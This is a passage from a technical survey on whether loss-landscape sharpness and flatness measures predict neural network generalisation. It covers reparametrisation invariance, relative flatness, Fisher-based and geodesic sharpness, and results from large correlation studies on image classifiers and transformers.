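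In practice the invariance is only approximate, because Kwon and colleagues add a small constant to each scale for numerical stability. A larger constant weakens the invariance further, as in Keskar and colleagues' measure, which adds 1 to the size of each weight. Kwon and colleagues treat this measure as a special case of adaptive sharpness, although Dinh and colleagues include it in their objection. In the two-parameter example, going from $a=1$ to $a=10$ raises it about ninefold, compared with fiftyfold for the trace, so scaling by the weights reduces the effect of rescaling but the added 1 prevents full invariance.

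### Relative flatness

Another fix is to multiply a layer's curvature by the squared norm of its weights. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2019) did this in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, measuring curvature by the trace or largest eigenvalue of the layer's Hessian. In the example, each layer has one weight, and the measure equals 1 for both layers at every $a$.

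They trained LeNet5, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with four initialisation schemes and four batch sizes, nine times each. The trace version had a correlation of 0.91 with the generalisation gap. They then rescaled the layers of every network by random factors between 5 and 25. This made the correlation very weak for the plain Hessian measures but left it unchanged for the new measures. Rescaling a single neuron still changed the new measures, however.

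Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, extended the measure. For a layer with weight matrix $w$, where row $w_s$ holds the weights into neuron $s$, they define relative flatness as

$$\kappa = \sum_{s,s'} \langle w_s, w_{s'}\rangle \operatorname{tr}(H_{s,s'}),$$

where $H_{s,s'}$ contains the second derivatives with respect to rows $s$ and $s'$. Despite the name, a low value means a flat network. The measure is invariant to rescaling layers and most single neurons. The exceptions are the neurons whose outputs feed the chosen layer, and normalising each of these outputs by its spread over the training sample removes them too.

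The formula includes the weights for a reason independent of rescaling. The layer receives features $\phi$ from the layers before it and computes $w\phi$. If a matrix $A$ perturbs the features, then $w(\phi + A\phi) = (w + wA)\phi$, so a relative change in the features has the same effect as a change in the weights proportional to the weights themselves. Petzka and colleagues split the generalisation gap into two parts, which are how well the training points represent the distribution and how much the loss rises when the features of those points change slightly. Relative flatness approximates the second part, but only if the correct label is constant near each training point. On synthetic data, the correlation between relative flatness and the gap weakened as the classes moved closer together and vanished when labels were no longer locally constant.

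### Fisher-based sharpness

The Fisher information matrix, $G$, measures how sensitive the network's predicted probabilities are to each direction of parameter change. Ahmed and colleagues define sharpness as $\operatorname{tr}(G^{-1}H)$, the curvature of the loss relative to the sensitivity of the predictions. Under a smooth, invertible change of parameters with derivative matrix $J$, $G$ becomes $J^{-\top}GJ^{-1}$, and $H$ at a minimum transforms in the same way. The product $G^{-1}H$ then becomes $J\,G^{-1}H\,J^{-1}$, which has the same trace, so in theory the measure is unchanged by any such change of parameters, including rescaling.

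The measure requires the inverse of $G$, which may not exist. In the two-parameter example, with Gaussian noise of variance 1 around the prediction, $G$ equals the Hessian given above and has determinant zero, so it has no inverse. Moving along the curve of minima changes no prediction, so the Fisher information in that direction is zero. The same happens whenever a continuous family of parameters gives the same function. Ahmed and colleagues assume that $G$ is positive definite near every minimum, which rules out the rescalings that the measure is meant to handle. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers*, describe the same degeneracy in transformers.

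For their experiments, Ahmed and colleagues keep only the diagonal of $G$ and add a constant $\lambda$, computing $\sum_i H_{ii}/(G_{ii}+\lambda)$. They acknowledge that this estimate is only approximately invariant. In the example, with $\lambda = 0.01$, it falls from 1.98 at $a=1$ to 1.50 at $a=10$, while the trace rises by much more.

### Attention layers

Transformers have a larger family of symmetries. An attention layer uses a query matrix $Q$ and a key matrix $K$ to compute how much each token draws on every other token, and only the product $QK^\top$ affects the result. Replacing $Q$ by $QA^{-1}$ and $K$ by $KA^\top$ leaves this product unchanged for any invertible matrix $A$. The layer's value and output matrices have the same symmetry. da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, calculate that in a layer with a single attention head the two symmetries make half the parameters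 redundant.

Adaptive sharpness meets the objection only when $A$ is diagonal, and in other cases it can do worse than plain sharpness. Suppose $q$ and $k$ are vectors with two entries and the loss is $\tfrac12(q\cdot k - 1)^2$. At $q=k=(1,0)$, the trace of the Hessian is 2, and it is still 2 if each diagonal entry is multiplied by the square of the corresponding weight. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees gives approximately $(0.71, 0.71)$ and leaves the function unchanged. The plain trace stays at 2, but the weighted trace falls to 1.

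da Silva and colleagues propose geodesic sharpness, which changes the worst-case rise in two ways. The size of a perturbation depends on whole weight matrices rather than single entries, in such a way that $A$ cannot affect it. The search also excludes the directions that leave the function unchanged, and it follows curved paths called geodesics instead of straight lines. In the two-parameter example, these paths multiply $u$ and $v$ by the same factor $e^B$, so $uv = e^{2B}$ whatever the value of $a$. Ignoring the curvature of the paths gives back adaptive sharpness in the case of simple rescaling. For attention layers no exact formula for the paths is available, so the method approximates them to second order, and it keeps the adaptive scaling for all other weights.

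| Measure | Symmetries removed | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive sharpness | Rescaling of layers and single neurons | Rotations and other mixing in attention layers |
| Relative flatness | Rescaling of layers and, after normalising the features, of single neurons | General mixing of the features that the layer receives |
| Fisher-based sharpness | Any smooth, invertible change of parameters, if $G$ has an inverse | Undefined when a continuous family of parameters gives the same function; the practical estimate is approximate |
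| Geodesic sharpness | Rescaling and all invertible mixing in attention layers | Symmetries that are too costly to remove |

Da Silva and colleagues tested the measure on 50 diagonal linear networks, which multiply pairs of parameters as in the example, and on two groups of transformers. The transformers were 72 versions of the image model CLIP, fine-tuned on ImageNet, and 35 versions of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues had run large-scale tests of adaptive sharpness in similar settings. The table gives Kendall correlations with the generalisation gap or, for the diagonal networks, with the test loss. The two geodesic columns use different definitions of the size of a perturbation.

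| Networks | Adaptive | Geodesic ("inv") | Geodesic ("mix") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal, synthetic data | −0.68 | −0.83 | −0.86 |
| CLIP, ImageNet | −0.41 | −0.71 | −0.70 |
| BERT, MNLI | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

Geodesic sharpness correlated more strongly with the generalisation gap than adaptive sharpness did in all three cases. For the diagonal networks, the gain cannot come from removing more symmetry, because they have only the simple rescaling that adaptive sharpness already removes. In the first two rows the correlation is negative, so sharper networks tended to generalise better. Someone with a new task would not know whether a high value was good or bad, and da Silva and colleagues say that this limits the measure's use for prediction until the sign of the correlation is explained. The BERT result also comes from a narrow range of gaps, with the 35 models differing by less than one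 percentage point.

### Whether training produces such rescalings

Defenders of plain sharpness can reply that ordinary training may never produce the rescaled copies of networks used in Dinh and colleagues' proofs. Sharpness might still rank the networks that training does produce by how well they generalise.

The two-parameter example supports this reply. Gradient descent with very small steps changes $u^2$ and $v^2$ at the same rate, so $u^2 - v^2$ keeps its starting value. A run that starts at $(0.1, 0.2)$ ends with $a \approx 0.99$ and a trace of 2.0002. To end at $a=10$, a run would have to start with $u^2 - v^2 = 99.99$, which requires a starting $u$ of about 10 or more. Small random starting weights therefore lead to balanced solutions.

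Real training runs differ in more than their starting weights, though. Kwon and colleagues varied four training settings and measured both kinds of sharpness on the resulting networks, without rescaling them. The first row below gives the Kendall correlation between each kind of sharpness and the generalisation gap across all the networks. Each of the other rows gives the correlation when only one setting varies.

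| Setting varied | Plain sharpness | Adaptive sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.174 | 0.636 |
| Batch size | 0.667 | 0.696 |
| Learning rate | 0.563 | 0.577 |
| Weight decay | −0.297 | 0.534 |
| Dropout rate | 0.102 | −0.092 |

Adaptive scaling makes almost no difference when only the batch size or the learning rate varies, but it reverses the sign of the correlation when weight decay, which directly controls the size of the weights, varies. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, gives correlations near zero for both measures. The reply therefore seems reasonable for networks trained with the same weight decay, but it fails when a comparison mixes networks whose training led to weights of different sizes.

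### A proxy that changes while the function does not

Even a measure with the right invariance can lose it when researchers replace it with something easier to compute. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, examined a common substitute for relative flatness in the last layer of a classifier. This layer has one row of weights per class. It multiplies each row by the features $h$ to give a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities $p$. Adding the same vector to every row raises all the scores equally, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Exact relative flatness does not change either. The proxy is an upper bound on it,

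$$\lVert W\rVert^2\,\lVert h\rVert^2\,(1-\lVert p\rVert^2),$$

and it grows with the squared size of the weights $W$.

In an example with two classes, a single feature with $h=1$, and rows of 1 and −1, relative flatness and the proxy are both 0.42. The proxy rises to 0.84 with rows of 2 and 0, and to 42.4 with rows of 11 and 9, although the probabilities and the exact relative flatness are the same in all three cases. Subtracting the average row from every row removes this variation and gives the lowest value the proxy can take for that function. The rise from 0.42 to 0.84 comes from the standard convention of setting one class's row to zero. Opazo proves that this convention doubles the proxy on average over the choice of class.

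The dependence matters most when researchers train networks to have a particular value of the proxy, as some have done to test whether flatness causes generalisation. Opazo prepared 45 pairs of networks with practically identical predictions and shifted the rows of one network in each pair to make its proxy 100 times as large. After one training step that included the proxy, the predictions differed in every pair. In five pairs of image classifiers, at least one predicted probability differed by 0.99 or more. With the repaired proxy, the predictions in each pair still matched almost to numerical precision after the step.

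The hundredfold shift was deliberate, and ordinary training produces much smaller shifts. In five image classifiers trained without a deliberate shift, the proxy started 10 to 12% above its repaired value, and weight decay moved it towards that value. This supports the reply about ordinary training, at least for this symmetry, although a change of convention can still double the proxy. In a separate test on grokking with five pairs of networks, Opazo kept the reported proxy about 100 times higher in one network of each pair by changing only the part of the weights that does not affect the function. Both networks in each pair began to generalise at the same step.

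Opazo also found an error, unrelated to symmetry, in a published robustness guarantee based on the proxy. The guarantee ignores the slope of the loss on each example because the average training loss is at a minimum, but a minimum only requires those slopes to average to zero. For example, with three identical inputs, two labelled 1 and one labelled 0, the best model assigns probability 2/3 to label 1, and the loss on each example still has a slope. A small change to one input raised its loss by more than 210 times the maximum the guarantee allows.

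### What invariance provides

An invariant measure gives the same value to every version of the same function. Without invariance, a correlation between sharpness and test error depends partly on how the weights happen to be scaled, as the random rescaling of the LeNet5 networks showed. But a measure can easily be invariant without predicting generalisation. Training accuracy is invariant under every reparametrisation, yet in experiments by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues it was nearly the same for networks trained on true labels and on random ones.

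Fisher-based sharpness can become uninformative in a similar way. For a model that fits its data perfectly under squared error with noise of variance 1, $G$ on the training inputs equals $H$, so $\operatorname{tr}(G^{-1}H)$ is just the number of parameters wherever the inverse exists. Ahmed and colleagues study classifiers with a different loss, for which the two matrices need not be equal.

Petzka and colleagues compared five measures on 110 LeNet5 networks trained on CIFAR-10 in different ways. Relative flatness correlated most strongly with the generalisation gap. The Fisher–Rao norm, the only one of the other four measures that is invariant to reparametrisation, had the weakest correlation, below even the plain Hessian trace.

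## Tests of the measures on many small networks

Keskar and colleagues compared only six pairs of networks. From 2019 onwards, several groups each trained hundreds or thousands of small image classifiers and checked whether the proposed measures ranked them correctly.

### How to test a measure

The experimenter trains a network for every combination of values of several hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate, batch size and depth. The experimenter then scores the measure by its Kendall correlation with the generalisation gap across all the networks.

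An invented example with six networks shows how this score can mislead.

| Learning rate | Batch size | Measure | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 32 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 128 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.03 | 32 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.03 | 128 | 3 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 32 | 6 | 11 |
| 0.01 | 128 | 5 | 12 |

The measure orders all 12 pairs with different learning rates correctly and all three pairs with the same learning rate incorrectly. Its Kendall correlation is $(12-3)/15 = 0.6$, which would be an excellent score in any of the studies below. But anyone who used it to choose a batch size would choose the worse one every time, and ranking the networks by learning rate alone would do better.

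Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, therefore scored measures on one hyperparameter at a time. They computed the Kendall correlation within each group of networks that differ only in, say, batch size, and averaged over the groups. Their main score, $\Psi$, is the mean of these averages over all the hyperparameters. In the example, the measure scores 1 for learning rate and −1 for batch size, so $\Psi$ is 0. In their data, a measure that ranked networks perfectly by depth and otherwise at random would have an overall correlation of 0.362 but a $\Psi$ of 0.11.

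A high $\Psi$ still does not show that sharpness affects generalisation. A higher learning rate might flatten the network and separately narrow the generalisation gap. Sharpness would then get the highest possible score for learning rate even if it had no effect on the gap.

Training loss is another confound. If every network trains for the same number of epochs, some fit the data more closely than others, and training loss alone can predict the generalisation gap. Jiang and colleagues therefore stopped each run when its loss reached about 0.01. The small differences that remained still gave training loss a $\Psi$ of 0.147. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) extends this kind of test to shifted test images but trains each CIFAR-10 network for 100 epochs, so differences in fit may affect its comparisons.

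Tuning the measure itself can also inflate its score. *Rényi Sharpness* introduces a family of measures with an adjustable parameter, and compares it with other measures using the parameter value that gave the highest correlation. Part of the Rényi measure's advantage may come from that choice.

### Average scores

Jiang and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with every combination of three values for each of seven hyperparameters, which gave $3^7 = 2{,}187$ networks. Including repeat runs and a second dataset of house numbers, SVHN, they trained more than 10,000 networks. They compared about 40 measures.

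Their sharpness measures use the largest perturbation of the weights that keeps training error at or below 10%. A network that tolerates only a small perturbation counts as sharp. Two of the versions below scale the perturbation to the size of the weights. The other two divide the norm of the weights by the size of the perturbation, as a PAC-Bayes bound does. The path norm multiplies the squared weights along each path from input to output, adds up the products and takes the square root. The spectral bound depends on the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input, multiplied across the layers.

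| Measure | Learning rate | Dropout | Depth | Overall | $\Psi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case sharpness, scaled to weights | 0.762 | 0.148 | 0.824 | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Worst-case sharpness with weight norm | 0.716 | −0.359 | 0.816 | 0.400 | 0.398 |
| Average-case sharpness with weight norm | 0.705 | −0.076 | 0.546 | 0.293 | 0.360 |
| Average-case sharpness, scaled to weights | 0.505 | −0.215 | 0.896 | 0.365 | 0.315 |
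| Path norm | 0.049 | 0.270 | 0.934 | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Weight norm | 0.174 | −0.516 | 0.330 | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| Distance from starting weights | −0.718 | −0.833 | 0.526 | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Spectral bound | −0.665 | −0.762 | −0.908 | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| True gap plus random noise | 0.536 | 0.657 | 0.717 | 0.714 | 0.487 |

For comparison, the last row gives the score of a measure equal to each network's true gap plus random errors of about two percentage points. The best sharpness measure scores slightly higher than this on $\Psi$ but much lower on the overall correlation. A $\Psi$ of 0.516 means that about a quarter of the comparisons are wrong on average.

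Apart from the path norm, the norm-based measures did badly. The spectral bound had a negative correlation for every hyperparameter, so networks with a larger bound tended to have a smaller generalisation gap, the opposite of what the bound's theory suggests. *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as Generalization Measures for DNNs Close to NTK Regime* (2026) still describes the evidence as strong for sharpness and weak for norms.

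The sharpness measures did worse when dropout was varied. More dropout narrowed the generalisation gap very consistently, with a correlation of 0.969, but three of the four sharpness measures ranked these networks wrongly more often than rightly. The near-zero correlations that Kwon and colleagues found for dropout also suggest that sharpness predicts its effect poorly.

Jiang and colleagues also measured how much knowing which of two networks is sharper helps predict which generalises better, when up to two of their hyperparameters are already known. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best sharpness measure scored 0.054, the highest of any measure. Knowing the true generalisation gap with errors of about five points would score 0.050. Sharpness adds some information to those two hyperparameters, but not much. The same test cannot be run with all seven hyperparameters known, because that would leave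 no networks to compare.

Bisla, Wang and Choromanska (2022), in *Low-Pass Filtering SGD for Recovering Flat Optima*, ran a similar study with 2,916 versions of ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Their own measure, the low-pass filter, is the average training loss with Gaussian noise added to the weights. All the networks stopped at nearly the same loss, so this measure ranks them in much the same way as the average rise in loss. The table gives Kendall correlations with the generalisation gap.

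| Setting varied | Low-pass filter | Hessian trace | Largest eigenvalue | Worst-case rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.996 | 0.981 | 0.975 | 0.961 |
| Momentum | 0.990 | 0.938 | 0.882 | 0.776 |
| Learning rate | 0.867 | 0.665 | 0.598 | 0.684 |
| Skip connections | 0.655 | 0.229 | −0.148 | −0.239 |
| Width | −0.762 | 0.158 | 0.070 | −0.130 |
| Batch normalisation | −0.085 | −0.081 | −0.089 | −0.098 |
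| All settings | 0.606 | 0.538 | 0.415 | 0.383 |

All four measures predict the effect of batch size almost perfectly and do well on momentum and learning rate, which also control how the optimiser moves. They do much worse on changes to the network itself. Every measure in the study was weak at predicting the effect of adding or removing batch normalisation, a common technique that standardises the signals inside a network using the statistics of each batch.

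When networks differ in width, the low-pass filter ranks most pairs the wrong way round. Bisla and colleagues suggest that a wider network can generalise better even at a sharper minimum. The size of the noise may also matter, since the same noise per weight moves a wider network further. With very small noise, the low-pass filter would rank networks much as the trace does. The trace has a weakly positive correlation for width, so the reversal probably comes from noise too large for the second-order approximation.

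### Worst cases

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020, *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*) argued that averages such as $\Psi$ hide failures, and that a theory of generalisation should be judged by its weakest prediction. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, varying width, depth, learning rate and training-set size. They defined an environment as a single change, such as going from depth 3 to depth 4 with everything else fixed. With ten random seeds on each side of the change, each environment had 100 comparisons. A measure's error in an environment is the share of comparisons in which it wrongly predicts which network has the larger generalisation gap, with larger differences in the gap counting for more. Random guessing would score 0.5 on average.

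The tests covered 24 measures in about 1.6 million comparisons. Each measure was wrong every time in at least one environment. The worst-case score cannot separate good measures from bad ones because all of them get the worst possible value. The results for each kind of change are more useful.

- **Training-set size.** Most measures correctly predicted that more data would narrow the gap. Some norm-based bounds instead grew with more data, mostly in shallow, narrow networks.
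- **Learning rate.** Norm-based measures did best here, whereas in Jiang and colleagues' study sharpness was far ahead of them.
- **Depth.** Every measure failed completely somewhere. One flatness measure based on PAC-Bayes did well from depth 3 to 4 but failed completely from 4 to 5, and almost all its failures were on CIFAR-10.
- **Width.** Only 328 of 4,000 environments changed the gap by more than the noise between seeds. Jiang and colleagues did not filter out this noise, so their low scores for width may partly reflect the lack of any real difference to predict.

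The two studies' results differ most clearly on depth. When depth varied on CIFAR-10, Dziugaite and colleagues found no measure that did much better than chance on average, while several in the earlier study had correlations above 0.8. Most of the earlier networks used dropout and the later ones did not, and the hyperparameter ranges also differed. A measure's score therefore depends partly on which networks the experimenter trained. In both studies, the path norm and the PAC-Bayes flatness measures did well on average, and the spectral measures did badly. On SVHN alone, some measures were reliable in about 90% of environments.

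Dziugaite and colleagues use a support vector machine, a kind of linear classifier, to explain how a measure can predict generalisation well and still fail. Training finds the smallest weights that separate the two classes by a fixed margin, and the norm of those weights gives a valid bound on the error. Doubling the weights afterwards doubles the norm without changing any predictions, so the norm is informative only because of how training set the weights.

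### Optimisers, training time and the probability of a function

Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021), in *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization*, tested flatness against the prior probability $P(f)$. This is the chance that a network with random starting weights gives every training and test image the same label as the trained network does. $P(f)$ depends only on the function the network computes, so changes to the weights that preserve the function, such as some kinds of rescaling, don't affect it.

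An older theorem links this quantity to error. If $P$ does not depend on the $m$ training examples, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every function $f$ that makes no training errors satisfies

$$\text{error}(f) \le \frac{\ln(1/P(f)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}.$$

With $m=500$, $\delta=0.05$ and $P(f)=e^{-100}$, the bound is about 0.21. The term $\ln(1/P(f))$ is a description length, as in Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's argument, but of the function instead of the weights. The bound also explains why flatness might predict generalisation. $P(f)$ is the total volume of parameters that give $f$, weighted by how likely each is at the start of training, and flatness is a local and imperfect sign of that volume.

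Nobody can count those parameters directly in a realistic network, so Zhang, Reid and colleagues estimated $P(f)$ using a Gaussian process, the distribution that the outputs of an infinitely wide random network follow. They trained a small fully connected network on 500 MNIST digits, and the same kind of network and a ResNet-50 on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of cars and cats. To get networks that fit these images perfectly but had different test errors, they added varying numbers of mislabelled images to the training data.

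With plain SGD, flatness correlated with test accuracy, though much more loosely than $\log P(f)$ did. With Adam, or with Entropy-SGD, a method designed to find flat regions, the correlation with flatness broke down for the fully connected networks. Test accuracy hardly changed, and $\log P(f)$ still correlated closely with it. For the ResNet-50, the correlation between flatness and test accuracy weakened less under Adam.

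They also followed one MNIST network during training. It reached zero training error at epoch 140 and then kept the same $P(f)$ for hundreds of epochs, while its sharpness kept falling because the training loss was still shrinking. At epoch 639 they rescaled its layers by a factor of 5.9. Sharpness rose abruptly, and because the network was now in a much steeper region, the next few steps of SGD briefly changed the function. The network then returned to nearly the same function, and its sharpness soon fell again. This supports the view that ordinary training rarely ends at the rescaled networks in Dinh and colleagues' proofs. But it also means comparing the sharpness of two networks makes sense only if they have trained to a similar point.

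The case for $P(f)$ also has weaknesses. Jiang and colleagues had warned that corrupting labels produces an artificial set of networks, on which a measure that detects the corruption will score well. Computing $P(f)$ also requires the test images, though not their labels. The measure is more useful for telling clean training data from corrupted data than for choosing between two optimisers that reach similar errors.

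In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) returned to these problems with a wider set of measures, mostly norms and PAC-Bayes bounds. They trained ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small images of clothing. On small training sets, switching from SGD to Adam at the same learning rate lowered the path norm from about 100,000 to about 0.1, and cutting Adam's learning rate tenfold raised it back to at least 100,000. Test error barely changed. The path norm had been among the better measures in both earlier studies.

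Zhang and Louis quantified this instability by taking pairs of networks with nearly equal test error and finding the factor by which a measure typically differed between them. Path norms, spectral distances and standard PAC-Bayes measures varied a lot. The number of parameters did not vary at all because it is fixed for each architecture, so stability alone does not make a measure useful. One PAC-Bayes measure was much less sensitive to the optimiser but gave nearly the same values for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, although the networks' test errors were very different.

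They prefer a bound based on the total prior probability of the functions that fit the training data. It ranked the three datasets correctly, but it does not depend on the optimiser, so it cannot compare two networks with the same architecture and training data.

### Sharpness together with complexity

Neyshabur and colleagues had argued for combining sharpness with weight size, but Jiang and colleagues found that removing the weight norm from their sharpness measures made little difference. Cheng and colleagues suspected that the problem was combining two quantities into one number. In their 2026 re-examination, they kept sharpness and complexity separate and made a prediction only when one network was lower on both. The contradiction rate is the share of these predictions that are wrong.

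They trained at least 48 networks in each setting and kept those with a training loss of 0.01 or less. The trace is scaled to the weights. The "large noise" columns below use random noise with a standard deviation equal to half the size of each weight. The function norm is the overall size of the network's outputs, before they become probabilities, on a fixed set of images. The table gives contradiction rates in per cent.

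| Networks | Trace, weight norm | Large noise, weight norm | Trace, function norm | Large noise, function norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 without batch normalisation | 49.5 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| VGG13 without batch normalisation | 61.0 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Mixed architectures and optimisers | 64.6 | 27.0 | 11.5 | 6.6 |
| WideResNet without batch normalisation | 51.0 | 40.0 | 27.7 | 31.3 |

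Combined with the weight norm, the trace does no better than chance in any row, while large noise does far better in the first two. Measuring curvature only at the minimum may therefore have made sharpness look like a worse measure than it is. The function norm still works when the networks come from different architectures and optimisers, but the weight norm does not. No measure tried worked well for the WideResNet without batch normalisation.

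These rates are not directly comparable with the earlier scores. The method makes no prediction when the two measures disagree, and those are likely to be the harder cases. Cheng and colleagues also define the gap by loss, whereas Jiang and colleagues used error rates. If a network gives a wrong class a score 5 higher than the right one, the loss on that image is about 5. Doubling all the network's outputs raises that loss to about 10 but does not change the error rate. The function norm also doubles, so it may partly predict how confident a network is in its mistakes rather than how many it makes.

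## Tests on large image models, transformers and language models

Most of the networks in the studies above were small convolutional classifiers. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested whether adaptive sharpness, which scales perturbations to the size of the weights, predicts generalisation in larger models and transformers. They would have counted it as a success if sharpness correlated strongly with test error, or at least if the flattest models all had low test error. They only compared models with the same architecture and training data, which made the test easier than those of Jiang and colleagues and Dziugaite and colleagues.

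### Six groups of models

One group was 56 vision transformers with about 86 million parameters each, trained from scratch on ImageNet with different amounts of weight decay, dropout and data augmentation. Their test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%. Another group had the same architecture but was first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger image collection. A third group was 72 versions of CLIP, nearly all fine-tuned on ImageNet with randomly chosen settings, and a fourth was 50 copies of BERT fine-tuned on MNLI that differed only in their random seed. Andriushchenko and colleagues also trained 200 ResNet-18s and 200 small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, and kept those with a training error of at most 1%.

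Their main measure is the largest rise in loss found when every weight can move by up to a fixed fraction of its own size, such as 0.2%. They also measured the average rise under random noise scaled to the weights. On CIFAR-10 they added unscaled versions and another way of limiting the perturbation, for a total of 12 definitions with four radii each.

Adaptive sharpness still depends on the scale of a classifier's outputs. If a network labels every training example correctly, multiplying its outputs by a large constant pushes both its loss and its sharpness towards zero without changing its predictions. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore computed each adaptive measure twice, once on the raw outputs and once after dividing each example's outputs by their standard deviation across the classes.

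The table gives Kendall correlations between adaptive sharpness and error at the second-smallest radius tested. A positive value means sharper models tended to have higher error. ImageNet-R contains drawings and other renditions of ImageNet objects, and CIFAR-10-C contains corrupted images. HANS contains sentence pairs for which shortcuts such as word overlap give wrong answers.

| Models and test data | Worst case, raw | Worst case, normalised | Average, raw | Average, normalised |
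|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, ImageNet | −0.42 | 0.08 | −0.44 | 0.44 |
| From scratch, ImageNet-R | −0.27 | 0.09 | −0.28 | 0.39 |
| ImageNet-21k first, ImageNet | −0.10 | −0.48 | −0.07 | −0.12 |
| ImageNet-21k first, ImageNet-R | −0.01 | −0.46 | −0.08 | −0.14 |
| CLIP, ImageNet | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.06 | −0.21 |
| CLIP, ImageNet-R | −0.51 | −0.39 | −0.34 | −0.02 |
| BERT, MNLI | 0.04 | −0.09 | −0.34 | −0.37 |
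| BERT, HANS (word overlap) | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.58 | −0.48 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | −0.05 | 0.29 | −0.53 | 0.05 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10-C | −0.10 | 0.16 | −0.56 | −0.06 |
| Small transformer, CIFAR-10 | −0.43 | −0.22 | −0.46 | −0.16 |
| Small transformer, CIFAR-10-C | −0.40 | −0.26 | −0.50 | −0.29 |

Two thirds of the correlations between sharpness and ordinary test error were negative, whereas the flat-minima argument predicts positive ones. Changing the definition of sharpness did not make them consistently positive. For the small transformers, all 48 combinations of definition and radius gave a negative correlation with CIFAR-10 test error, and for ResNet-18 the values ranged from −0.53 to 0.30. The flattest models also did not reliably generalise best.

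The radius can also change the sign of the correlation. For the transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet, the raw average-case value was −0.55 at a radius of 0.05 and 0.13 at 0.2.

The ImageNet correlations may have been poor because the models had not reached a minimum. Away from a minimum, the loss has a slope, and the worst-case rise under small perturbations depends mainly on that slope rather than the curvature. But the CIFAR-10 networks were much closer to a minimum, and their correlations were no better. The MNLI result is weak evidence because the 50 BERT models had nearly the same accuracy on MNLI, whereas their errors on the word-overlap part of HANS ranged from 45% to 95%, which gave a real difference to predict.

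### Sharpness and the learning rate

Sharpness did correlate with the learning rate. Near a minimum with curvature $\lambda$ in some direction, a gradient descent step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1-\eta\lambda$. If $\lambda$ exceeds $2/\eta$, each step overshoots and lands further away. With a learning rate of 0.6 and the valley's steeper curvature of 4, for example, the distance grows by a factor of 1.4 per step. Training with a high learning rate can therefore settle only where the landscape is fairly flat. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, describe how the largest eigenvalue typically climbs during training until it reaches about $2/\eta$ and then hovers there, a state called the edge of stability. For optimisers such as Adam, a similar limit applies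 to the curvature after the optimiser has rescaled the parameters.

That argument concerns plain sharpness, but Andriushchenko and colleagues found that adaptive sharpness also fell as the learning rate rose. The pattern was clearest among CIFAR-10 networks with the same data augmentation. Within these subgroups, sharpness in ResNets correlated strongly and positively with test error. The correlation disappeared when they pooled the subgroups, because augmentation changed the test error in ways that sharpness did not capture. The small transformers had no strong positive correlation even within subgroups.

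This may explain much of the earlier success of sharpness measures. Batch size, momentum and learning rate all control the amount of noise in SGD, and Andriushchenko and colleagues argue that varying these settings mostly shows the same trend several times. In Bisla and colleagues' study, sharpness predicted the effects of these three settings best.

### Sharper models out of distribution

In the table, 21 of the 24 correlations with error on shifted data are negative. The strongest for CLIP, measured with a smaller radius, was −0.67 on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers find difficult. The learning rate may explain this. CLIP had learned its features from far more varied images than ImageNet contains, and fine-tuning with a high learning rate changes those features more, producing a flatter model that does worse on sketches and unusual photographs. ResNets trained from scratch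 have no earlier features to lose, and a high learning rate often improves their generalisation. Whether low sharpness is a good sign can therefore depend on whether a model is fine-tuned or trained from scratch.

The learning rate cannot explain the BERT results, because those models differed only in their random seed. The average-case correlation of −0.58 on HANS is too strong to be chance among 50 models, but it shrank to −0.16 at a larger radius and was positive on another part of HANS. Sharpness might indicate which shortcuts a model uses, but nobody could have predicted the sign of the correlation.

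### Whether a better measure restores the correlation

One measure in the table, normalised average-case sharpness, did correlate positively with error for transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet. The correlations were 0.42 to 0.46 with test error across three radii, and 0.29 to 0.44 with error on five shifted test sets. When the same architecture was first trained on ImageNet-21k, the correlations with ImageNet error were −0.11 to −0.25.

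Later work on the symmetries of attention layers strengthened some correlations, but their sign still differed between models. Da Silva and colleagues' geodesic sharpness still correlated negatively with the generalisation gap for CLIP, and only weakly positively for BERT.

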